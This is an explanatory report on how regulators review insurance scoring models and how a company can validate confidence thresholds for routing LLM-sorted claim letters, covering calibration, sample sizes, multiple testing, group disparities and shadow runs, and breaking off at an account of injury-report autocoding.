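The FTC sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest. After the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was 1.7. Low scorers mostly filed more claims rather than larger ones, except under comprehensive coverage, which includes theft.

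The scores predicted claim rates for groups, not which individuals would file claims. Drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth filed 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars, more than twice the rate in the highest-scoring tenth. Even in the lowest tenth, at least 88% of cars had no collision claim in a year.

The FTC notes that the Texas Department of Insurance had reached a similar result in 2004 and 2005. The department studied six large insurers, using each company's own scoring model, and found that drivers with higher scores cost less because they filed fewer claims. This held with or without controls for other risk factors. University of Texas researchers had reported in 2003 that low scorers also filed larger claims, but they didn't make clear which types of car coverage they studied, so a different mix of coverages may explain the disagreement.

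The FTC also found that African Americans and Hispanics were heavily overrepresented among the lowest scores. Adding the score to the FTC's model raised average predicted claims costs by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered them by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

One possible explanation was that the score worked as a stand-in for race. To test this, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model, which separated the score's effect from differences between those groups. The increase fell from 10% to 8.9% for African Americans and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanics, so by this measure the stand-in effect accounted for 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points. The score also predicted claims within each minority group, which it couldn't do if it were only a stand-in for race. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted well and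 had smaller gaps between groups.

State regulators and consumer advocates attacked the findings at a congressional hearing that October, according to Insurance Journal's *Striking a balance on the debate over the use of credit-based insurance* (2007). FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the report. Four advocacy groups complained that the industry had selected the data, and compared this to studying tobacco's health effects with data chosen by tobacco companies, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. The five insurers had already supplied the same data for a study that industry trade associations commissioned.

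The FTC checked the insurers' figures against a separate claims database from ChoicePoint, a data company that also sold the score being tested. The two sources generally agreed for the same year, which is good evidence that the insurers hadn't misreported their claims. But the database covered the same customers, so the comparison can't show whether the results would have differed for other insurers' customers.

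The comparison also included the following six months. Drivers with low scores still cost insurers more, but costs varied much less with score for collision coverage and somewhat less for property damage. Six months of claims is a noisy sample, but a regulator who saw only the first year's results could have overestimated how much costs would vary with score later.

Nobody had established why credit history predicted car claims, and the FTC said it lacked the evidence to choose between the proposed explanations. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other groups replied that if insurers didn't have to show a connection, they could set prices by hair color. Their objection was about fairness. An unexplained correlation is also a practical risk, both for insurance scores and for a language model's self-reported confidence, because nobody can say in advance what would make it disappear.

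### How state reviewers examine a model

In 2002, a national group of state legislators issued the main model law on credit information in insurance, which required insurers to file their scoring models with the state insurance department. By June 2006, 27 states had adopted this law or a very similar one, and seven others had their own filing requirements. Depending on the state and the type of insurance, an insurer may need approval before charging new rates, or may start charging them when it files or soon afterwards.

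Regulators coordinate this work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators. Its 2020 white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, lists information that a reviewer can request, including the source and quality of the data, the effect of each variable, the model's results on data not used to build it, and a plausible explanation of how each variable relates to the risk of loss. If a vendor built the model, the insurer may have to get this information from the vendor.

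Reviewers also look at lift charts. An analyst sorts policies by predicted cost, divides them into equal groups, and compares each group's predicted and actual costs. Suppose an invented insurer does this with 50,000 policies that it did not use to build its model:

| Group of 10,000 cars | Predicted cost per car | Actual cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest predicted cost) | $300 | $330 |
| 2 | $400 | $410 |
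| 3 | $500 | $490 |
| 4 | $600 | $590 |
| 5 (highest predicted cost) | $700 | $680 |

Actual costs rise from group to group, and the last group costs 2.1 times as much as the first, so the model ranks groups of drivers well. The average prediction is also right, at $500. But the model predicted a ratio of 2.3, so it slightly exaggerates the differences between groups. If the insurer based prices on these predictions, it would charge the safest drivers slightly too little and the riskiest slightly too much.

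The chart can't show whether the model estimates costs accurately for different kinds of drivers within a group. Suppose 2,000 of the drivers in group 5 have short credit histories because they moved to the country recently. They cost $480 each, while the other 8,000 cost $730. The average is still $680, so the chart looks the same. But the model overestimates the cost of each recent arrival by $220, or $440,000 a year in total. A reviewer would find this only by asking for a separate chart for those drivers.

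A lift chart also can't show how much a new score adds to the information an insurer already uses. For that, analysts use a double lift chart, which sorts policies into groups by the ratio of the new model's prediction to the old one's. The models disagree most about the policies in the first and last groups, and the better model is the one whose predictions are closer to actual costs there.

Under the US Actuarial Standards Board's modeling standard, No. 56, an actuary should check that a model suits its intended purpose. An actuary who relies on someone else's model should also make a reasonable attempt to understand, in general, how it works and what its limits are. An actuary could plausibly do this for a purchased confidence score, since it doesn't require being able to explain every output.

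State review also differs from most validation in lending because regulators consider whether using a score is acceptable, as well as whether the score is accurate. Evidence that the scores predict claims doesn't settle whether their use is acceptable. In 2006 Hawaii banned credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through their regulation of rates. Lenders face some similar limits, such as Regulation B's restrictions on using age.

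### What regulators have added for AI

Filing rules apply to the models that set prices. An insurer generally doesn't file the software that sorts or fast-tracks its claims, so regulators need another way to learn about it.

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that covers claims as well as pricing. It tells insurers to maintain a written program of controls for their AI systems and reminds them that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI. The bulletin takes effect in a state only if that state's regulator issues it. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026.

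Regulators have since been testing a set of questions to find out what insurers actually do. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began a pilot in March 2026 that was due to run through September. The NAIC (2026) reported that some states used the questions in formal examinations and others in general inquiries. The NAIC has renamed the question set from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It planned to adopt a final version at its fall meeting in mid-November.

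The NAIC (2026) released version 5.0 for comment at the end of August. It has four parts. Regulators first ask how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what. They can then ask about its controls, its high-risk models and the data behind them. For a high-risk model, the insurer gives the version number, the known limitations, the date of the last test, and how it checks accuracy and detects deterioration. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, and the NAIC says its questions about insurers' AI programs do not create new requirements.

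The evidence that regulators accept will matter more than the number of questions. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August that a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control. He suggested looking for cases where monitoring led an insurer to adjust a threshold, or where a person overruled the system. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he hears this mostly in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation.

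Rules for vendors are less advanced. In December 2025, the NAIC released for comment a proposed framework for regulating outside suppliers of data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). It was still discussing revisions the following March, Silverstein (2026) reports. Insurers already relied on a few vendors around 2007. Among insurers that used credit-based scores, those with about half of the group's market share bought the scores from outside, nearly all from two companies.

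Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected traits. The state adopted governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

A separate Colorado draft from 2023 proposed a statistical test for life insurers. The insurer would estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. If the gap was large enough, the insurer would have to investigate which outside data had caused it. The FTC's stand-in test began with the score's predictive power, but Colorado's would begin with each group's outcomes, so a score could do well on the FTC's test and still trigger an investigation under Colorado's.

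California's insurance department is still gathering information on how insurers use and oversee AI. It will hold a public workshop on December 15 and has asked insurers to respond to its questions by December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Secrecy, staffing and delay

Insurers regard their scoring models as trade secrets. Most told the FTC that they used different models in states that made filed models public, to avoid helping competitors elsewhere. Publication can therefore leave regulators and customers seeing a model that the insurer uses nowhere else. This is a good reason not to publish models, but a weak reason not to show them to a regulator in confidence. The NAIC intends to keep the answers to its questions confidential. A lift chart also reveals very little about the model's formula.

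State insurance departments may not have enough people who understand these systems. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, said regulators most want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". Sharing the work helps, and the pilot states have met almost weekly to compare experiences. A small department can also require the insurer to do the testing, then spend its own time reviewing the results. But an overstretched examiner may accept "a human is in the loop" without asking about the cases that no human sees.

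Review is also slow. Nearly three years passed between the bulletin and the planned adoption of the questions, and a vendor could replace a language model several times in that period. If insurers had to refile after every update, they might keep using a worse model to avoid the paperwork. Imsirovic suggests deciding in advance which changes require a new review. The insurer could then run the tests itself and keep the results for the next examination.

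### Using these checks on a claims threshold

Suppose the company with 10,000 claim letters a month is an insurer. The NAIC draft lists claims triage and fast-tracking as uses of AI, but regulators would ask the most detailed questions about systems that can affect the outcome for a particular customer. The company could call letter sorting a back-office task unless the sorting determined which customers were paid that week.

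One question in the draft is how a company finds and resolves errors in systems that affect consumers. To answer it, the company would need to check a random sample of the 7,000 automated letters. If it also has a second signal, such as agreement among repeated answers, it could use the checked letters to draw a double lift chart and see which signal to trust when the two disagree.

Two rules from the 2002 model law would also work well for claims processing. Insurers could not use credit information as the sole basis for denying coverage. Under a comparable rule for claims, a low confidence score could be grounds for sending a letter to a human reviewer, but never for rejecting the claim. Insurers also had to recalculate the price for a customer whose credit record turned out to be wrong. Similarly, a claims processor would have to find and reprocess earlier letters when an audit uncovers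 a repeated error.

The insurer would still have to decide whether the delays are acceptable. Suppose letters handled automatically get a response in two days and reviewed letters in 12. If 80% of typed letters pass the threshold but only 40% of handwritten ones do, the average wait is four days for typed letters and eight for handwritten ones. This could happen even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for both. If older customers are more likely to write by hand, they wait longer on average, so the insurer would need to test the threshold by group as well as overall.

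A car insurer can argue that a low credit-based score is related to the customer's expected claims. A low confidence score may only mean that the model reads handwriting poorly, which is a poor reason to make someone wait for money. The company could fix most of this without changing the score. If it hired enough staff to answer reviewed letters in three days, the average waits would be 2.2 and 2.6 days.

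## What should be shown before a confidence threshold goes live?

Before a company stops checking the cases above a confidence threshold, it should show that their error rate is below a limit set in advance. The evidence has to come from a random sample of the company's own recent cases, run through the exact model and prompt it will use. The company should also show that the score works better than a simpler method and that the result holds for each large group of customers.

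### Writing the test down first

The first document is a statement of intended use, which can fit on one page. For the claim letters, it would name the letters covered, the categories, the letters that always go to a person (court papers, for instance) and what happens to a letter after it passes. It also has to define an error. If a letter contains both a claim and a complaint and the model picks one of them, someone must decide whether that counts as an error before the results are in, because afterward the project team will be tempted to decide in the model's favor.

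The same page sets the pass mark: the highest acceptable error rate in the automated stream, how sure the company wants to be that the rate is within that limit, and the lowest coverage that would make the project worthwhile. Researchers sometimes commit to their rules in advance too. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, fixed their sample, threshold and scoring rules in writing before sending the first request of their main study.

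The company then freezes the model version and the prompt, and freezes the threshold once testing has settled it. After that, a change to any of the three calls for a new test, because even rewording the prompt without changing its meaning can move several percent of cases across a threshold.

Some vendors make this difficult. Yao and colleagues tested three commercial services that return a probability for each option of a fixed multiple-choice question, which is roughly what a letter sorter needs. Two named a dated model version in every response. The third, OpenAI's, was a public beta whose model name had no version, so a customer could not tell from the name whether the model had changed. It also rounded probabilities to two decimals, so a threshold of 0.975 would in practice be 0.98.

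### Collecting and labeling the letters

Test letters should be a random sample of real traffic, including bad scans, over a period long enough to cover unusual events such as storms. A vendor's sample documents are usually cleaner than real ones, and the project team tends to pick letters it remembers. The test should exclude letters the team used while writing the prompt, because the prompt may fit them too well.

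The people who label the letters shouldn't see the score or the model's category. A clerk who sees "motor claim, 0.97" will probably agree with it in doubtful cases, which makes the model look more accurate. Old staff decisions don't have this problem, but they contain other mistakes.

Even a few labeling mistakes matter when the target is strict. Suppose clerks mislabel 2% of letters and the company wants to show an error rate under 1%. A perfect model would then appear wrong on 2% of letters, and would have about a 1 in 400 chance of showing no apparent errors in 299 letters. So two clerks should label each letter separately, and a third should settle any disagreements. If the company rechecks labels after seeing the results, it should recheck a random sample of the apparent successes as well as the apparent errors, because rechecking only the errors can only lower the measured error rate.

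For some categories, the right label depends on who reads the letter. In one dataset used in *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), local annotators in each of 38 language regions rated the same items for toxicity. The local rating differed from the English one 54% of the time. Whether a letter is a "complaint" may also depend on the reader, and a company with that problem needs a written definition before more labels.

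### Setting the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the model has sorted a letter correctly, $r$ the cost of having a person review it, and $L$ the cost of an error. If reviewers never make mistakes, automating a letter pays when its expected error cost is less than the review:

$$(1-p)\,L < r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

With a $5 review and a $200 error, the threshold is 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. But reviewers do make mistakes. If they get a share $e$ of letters wrong, sending a letter to them costs $r + eL$, and the threshold falls:

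$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L} - e$$

With $e$ = 0.02, it is 0.955. A company that assumes perfect reviewers will send them too many letters.

At these costs, the hypothetical company's current threshold of 0.90 costs $49,000 a month more than manual review would. The 560 errors in its automated stream cost $112,000 a month. If staff reviewed all 7,000 letters instead, the reviews would cost $35,000 and the reviewers' 140 errors another $28,000.

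$L$ should include the claimant's losses, which vary by letter. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 0.75 for an error that costs $20 to reroute and 0.999 for one that causes a missed deadline and costs $5,000. Setting a separate threshold for each category may still miss the expensive errors, because the software only knows the category that the model assigned. If the model mistakes a deadline letter for a change of address, the software applies the change-of-address threshold.

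The rule also needs the true probability $p$, and a reported score is not that probability unless the scores are calibrated. Suppose the company labels 2,000 letters and finds the following:

| Reported score | Letters | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
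| Below 0.90 | 600 | 188 | 31% |

Nearly all the overconfidence is between 0.90 and 0.95. With perfect reviewers, automation saves money when the error rate is below 2.5%, so the company should automate letters with reported scores of 0.97 and above. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, automation saves money when the error rate is below 4.5%, and the cutoff drops to 0.95. If an error cost only $50, the formula for perfect reviewers would give a cutoff of 0.90, and a manager who applied that cutoff to the reported scores would automate 400 letters of which a quarter were wrong.

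### Correcting the scores

The logistic formula in the discussion of bank guidance above is a form of Platt scaling. It has only two numbers to estimate, so a few hundred labeled cases are often enough. But its curve is smooth, so it would fit the sudden drop in the table badly.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It starts from the observed accuracy at each score level and merges neighboring levels when the higher one is less accurate. If the 200 letters between 0.98 and 0.99 had five errors and the 200 just below them had two, it would merge the two groups and give all 400 letters the same corrected score, 0.9825. This method can fit a sudden drop in accuracy, but it also fits random variation. In the table, it would assign 1.00 to the top group because none of those 400 letters was wrong, although that result is consistent with an error rate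 of up to about 0.7%.

With either method, the company should fit the correction on different letters from those in the final test.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a threshold for routing between two models, using 75,000 labeled search queries from a photo management system. A model with 4 billion parameters extracts details such as the camera and lens, and a model with 12 billion takes over when the first model's confidence score is low. The score is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, rather than self-reported confidence. Isotonic regression on 22,500 of the queries cut calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte then chose the lowest-cost threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.91, compared with 0.932 for the large model alone. On the 37,500 test queries, the average cost fell by 31%, from 3.02 to 2.08 times the cost of one small-model run.

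The saving is probably smaller than that. The paper's cost formula counts only the large model for an escalated query, but the small model has to run first to produce the score. The reported averages imply that about 53% of queries were escalated. Counting both models for those queries raises the average cost to about 2.61 and cuts the saving to about 13%.

Kotte also concludes that calibration matters more than tuning the threshold. But isotonic regression keeps the queries in the same order, apart from ties, so a threshold tuned on the uncorrected scores could have escalated much the same queries. The company still needs calibration for the cost rule, which requires knowing what a score means.

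Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) illustrate that limit in *BAS*. They asked models to report their confidence on hard factual questions, then corrected the scores with isotonic regression. Calibration error for GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 4%, and small sets of labeled answers were enough for most of the improvement. But the model got only about 9% of those questions right, and using its corrected scores to decide when to answer was almost exactly as good as never answering.

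### How many letters are enough?

Only letters that pass the threshold count as evidence about the automated stream, so the company can save labor by running the model first and labeling a random sample of the letters that pass.

Suppose it wants to claim an error rate under 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that $n$ random letters would all be right is $0.99^n$. At $n$ = 299 this drops just below 0.05. A stream with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore get through 299 checks without an error less than one time in 20, which is what "95% confidence" means here. If the company wants to allow one error, it needs the smallest $n$ for which

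$$0.99^n + n\,(0.01)\,(0.99)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

and that is 473.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Letters needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5% wrong | 119 | 188 |
| Under 1% wrong | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% wrong | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company has to choose the row and column before it starts checking letters. If it checks 299 letters, finds one error and then extends the sample to 473, a stream with a 1% error rate has two chances to pass, and the risk of approving it rises from 5% to 7.6%.

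These are minimum sample sizes, and good systems will often fail at the minimum. A stream with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one error in 299 letters, which is enough to fail. With 2,000 letters and an allowance of 12 errors, the same stream would pass about 79% of the time. A company that expects to be close to its limit should plan for the larger sample.

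It's also worth checking early whether the target is within reach. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on the share of cases a system must withhold. If the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and the automated stream may contain at most a share $\alpha$ of errors, then

$$\text{share withheld} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

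The model in the example gets 300 of 2,000 letters wrong, or 15%. To bring the error rate down to 1% among the letters it handles without staff, at least 14% of all letters must go to staff, even if the score ranks them perfectly. If the company needs 90% coverage to justify the project, it can look for a better model at this point.

### Testing several thresholds on the same letters

The sample sizes above apply to a single threshold chosen before anyone looked at the labels. In practice, an analyst tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that seems to meet the target, which tends to be the one that benefited most from chance in that sample.

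A threshold that only just meets a target on one sample is as likely as not to miss it on the next. For each of 51 languages, Yao and colleagues picked a threshold that kept errors within 5% on half of their test items, then applied it to the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The error rate on the second half exceeded 5% in 49% to 53% of cases, depending on the service. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) set a threshold for 97% accuracy with one of their methods but got 94.2% on answers they had held back, nearly twice the intended error rate.

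A statistical test for each threshold doesn't solve this on its own. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, running 20 tests raises the total risk above 5%, even though the tests overlap because a loose threshold accepts everything a strict one does.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. For each threshold, the analyst assumes the error rate is above the limit and calculates how likely so few errors would be if that were true. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so with four thresholds, each has to pass at 1.25%.

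A method called fixed sequence testing wastes less of the data. The analyst goes from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. For the claim letters and a limit of 1%, the result would be:

| Threshold | Letters at or above | Errors found | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 0.98 | 600 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
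| 0.97 | 800 | 5 | 3 | Fail, stop |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 12 | not tested | |

The company can use 0.98. With Bonferroni's correction, it would have approved nothing, since neither passing result is strong enough at 1.25%. The method needs no correction because it can approve a bad threshold only if the first truly bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, the order of the thresholds must not depend on the labels.

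At 0.97 the observed error rate was 0.6%, below the limit, but 800 letters are too few to rule out a true rate of 1%. Under the cost rule, the best cutoff was 0.97 or even 0.95, so the 1% limit reduces coverage somewhat. At 0.98 the company would automate about 3,000 letters a month instead of 7,000, with probably fewer than 30 errors instead of 560.

Conformal methods are related and easy to misapply here. Basic conformal prediction uses labeled cases to produce a set of possible answers for each new case, so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 95% of all cases. A company might automate the letters whose set contains a single category, but the 95% applies to all letters together, so more than 5% of the automated ones could be wrong. If 7,000 of 10,000 letters get a single category and all 500 misses fall among those, about 7% of the automated letters are misclassified.

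Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee requires the error measure to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among accepted cases can move either way, because a slightly looser threshold may admit a run of correct answers. The paper therefore offers a guarantee that holds only approximately, for large samples.

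Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact case in which a published rule of this type misses its target. The rule takes the loosest threshold that passes on the calibration data. Their fix uses one set of labeled cases to certify a safe starting threshold and a separate set to see how far it can be loosened. It controls the error rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, which is weaker than a statement about the one threshold a company ends up with. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the stronger statement about a single threshold, using exact binomial limits like those in the tables above.

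These guarantees have held up in tests, but few systems qualify for one. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with error targets of at most 20% at 90% confidence. Depending on the statistical method, 51 to 80 combinations could be certified, and the certified thresholds exceeded their error targets less than 0.5% of the time over five repetitions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies exact binomial limits to an AI judge with a second attempt at uncertain cases. It reports error rates at or below the target in every setup tested.

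All of them assume that future cases resemble the test cases. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 missed a 10% target. That test was severe, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, but milder changes also increase errors. A threshold of 0.5 on the best score that Alves and Vermeersch tested gave 95% accuracy on familiar kinds of questions and 88% on six unfamiliar datasets. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted thresholds to allow 5% errors in English, then applied them to German and French versions of a test about whether one sentence follows from another, and got error rates of 7.8% to 12.4%. A certificate for the claim letters is valid only while the letters and the model stay much the same, so the company has to keep checking after launch.

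### Does the score beat something simpler?

Alves and Vermeersch, who work at an AI company, compared eight scores for the answers of one small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The model was right 81% of the time. Five of the scores show the range:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of hidden states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
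| Separate classifier that reads only the text | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| The same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

The two scores with the lowest calibration error were useless for automation. Self-reported confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and no threshold on it reached 90% accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found that larger models do much better at this, so the table shows why the comparison is needed but doesn't justify rejecting self-reports in general.

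For the claim letters, the natural baseline is a rule that uses only the category. If the model is right on 99.5% of the letters it labels as changes of address, whatever score it reports, the company could automate that category and leave the rest to staff. The company doesn't need the confidence score unless using it would automate more letters at the same error rate.

The comparison should be in money where possible. On the 2,000 test letters, assuming reviewers make no mistakes, a threshold of 0.98 saves 600 reviews worth $3,000 and lets one $200 error through, for a net gain of $2,800. A threshold of 0.97 has a net gain of $3,000. A threshold of 0.90 saves $7,000 in reviews but lets through $22,400 in errors, for a net loss of $15,400.

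The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Wu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, is meant for comparisons where the costs aren't known. For a given threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays exactly when the probability of being right is above $t$. This is the cost rule again: a $5 saving against a net loss of $195 is a ratio of 1 to 39, which corresponds to $t$ = 0.975. BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so an answer with confidence $s$ earns

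$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under BAS, a right answer given with 0.95 confidence scores 0.95, and a wrong one scores −2.05. At 0.99 confidence, a wrong answer scores −3.62. In tests, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error on factual questions (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama had more wrong answers with confidence close to 1.

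BAS is good at exposing this kind of error, which calibration error largely misses, but it has two drawbacks for a company with one threshold. It gives thresholds of 0.2 and 0.975 equal weight, although Wu and colleagues describe a weighted version. Its penalty for a wrong answer also grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, so results depend on how the analyst treats a reported 100%. The penalty is 3.62 if 100% is counted as 0.99, and 5.91 if it is counted as 0.999. A company that knows its own costs should use those instead, and BAS is more useful for drawing up a shortlist of models.

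### Results for each task and group

An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group, just as the insurer's lift chart did. If 90% of the automated letters are typed and 10% are handwritten, with error rates of 0.4% and 6% respectively, the overall error rate is 0.96%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that raising a confidence threshold often widens the accuracy gap between such groups and others, even though the harder cases can be sent to people. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets and raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy improved every time, but the worst-off group usually gained less than the others. On one text dataset, withholding half the cases raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the next-worst from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from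 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

This happens because the models learned shortcuts. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Raising the threshold doesn't remove these errors, because it only filters out low-confidence predictions. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that evened out accuracy between groups, higher thresholds helped every group. That method requires knowing the groups during training. A company that buys its model can't retrain it, but it can measure the gap between groups.

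Groups can also differ in how often the system helps them. In the 51-language test, Yao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 on requests to a digital assistant. OpenAI's model correctly recognized a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English request would skip the queue. Overall, the model's coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Across the three services, even among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. For OpenAI's model, calibration error hardly differed between languages, so it did not reveal the gap.

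Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't close the gap between English and other languages. When each threshold was fitted to the same 5% error rate, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Translating requests into English first worked better. At a threshold of 0.9, it reduced the gap from 8.6–11.7 points to about one point.

Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in 16 African languages. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Platt scaling cut calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left that share unchanged. Perfectly ranking the same answers by confidence would have raised it to 51%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half the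 shortfall. A company in this position should leave those languages to staff until it has a better model.

Small groups take longer to test. If 3% of the letters are in Spanish and 30% of those pass the threshold, the company gets 90 automated Spanish letters a month and needs more than three months to collect 299. Until then, it can send all Spanish letters to staff if the queue is short enough that the wait doesn't disadvantage the people in it.

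### A shadow run

The last step is to run the whole system on live letters for a month or so without letting it decide anything. The model sorts and scores each letter, the software records which stream it would have gone to, and staff handle every letter as before, without seeing the scores.

A shadow run can reveal problems that a test on old letters can't. Coverage may be far from the forecast because the mix of letters has changed. The model may also return nothing, as OpenAI's service did for 0.3% of the requests in the main study by Yao and colleagues. That rate would mean 30 letters a month here, and the company needs to know that its software sends them to a person instead of treating a missing score as a pass.

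The run also supplies fresh labels, because staff sort every letter anyway, though some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose 3,000 letters would have passed the threshold, and the model is wrong on 1% of them and staff on 2%. If their mistakes are independent, the model and staff will disagree on about 89 letters, and staff will be wrong on two-thirds of those. Someone senior should settle the disagreements and also read a random sample of the letters on which the model and staff agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

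### Can a small firm afford this?

The objection is reasonable, because two clerks labeling 299 letters at $5 a letter each cost $2,990 before anyone has written a plan or run a test. That is trivial for the company with 10,000 letters a month, since the 280 errors it didn't plan for cost $56,000 every month. A firm with 100 letters a month would automate perhaps 70 and save $350 a month, so the labeling alone would use up more than eight months of savings, and the firm should probably keep having people read all its letters.

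For firms in between, the amount of checking required already depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs $20 and a review $5, automation breaks even at an error rate of 25%. Finding no errors in 11 randomly chosen letters is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below that, and one person could check them in a morning. If an error costs $5,000, break-even is at 0.1%, and the firm would need 2,995 letters without an error. Most small firms will never collect that many, so staff should continue to handle those letters.

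A small firm can also drop the steps meant to increase coverage. It needs no correction for multiple testing if it tests only one strict threshold, and no recalibration if the stream passes the error test directly. It should still set the pass mark in advance, choose letters at random and hide the score from whoever checks them, because these steps take almost no effort.

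## How has score-based routing performed in real operation?

Score-based routing has worked in several large operations, though nearly all the published results come from scores that developers fitted to labeled examples. These results show that routing can work after validation, but not that a language model's self-reported confidence is good enough to route on. Public error figures from live systems that route on self-reported confidence appear to be rare, and the closest recent evidence is a simulation.

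| System | Source of the score | Rule | Share with less human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US injury survey | Classifier trained on past human codes | Use the machine's code above a threshold | 71% to 94% of codes in 2019, depending on the field |
| Swedish breast screening | Risk score from an image model | One radiologist for scores of 1 to 9, two for 10 | Roughly 7 in 8 mammograms |
| Texas school tests | Regression that predicts agreement with a human scorer | Send the lowest tenth to people | 72% of answers in spring 2024 |
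| Epic sepsis model | Regression on patient records | Alert at 6 or more | 82% of hospital stays |
| Math conversations (simulation) | Self-reported confidence | Send low scores to a larger model | No people involved |

### Coding injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries each year. Each description gets up to six codes, for things like the worker's occupation and the injured body part. This resembles sorting claim letters, since both tasks assign short texts to categories from a fixed list.

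*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau moved coding from people to software. The bureau trained its classifiers on about 1.3 million coded cases. For each new case, a classifier calculates a probability for every possible code, and the software assigns the most likely code if its probability exceeds a threshold. Staff code the remaining cases.

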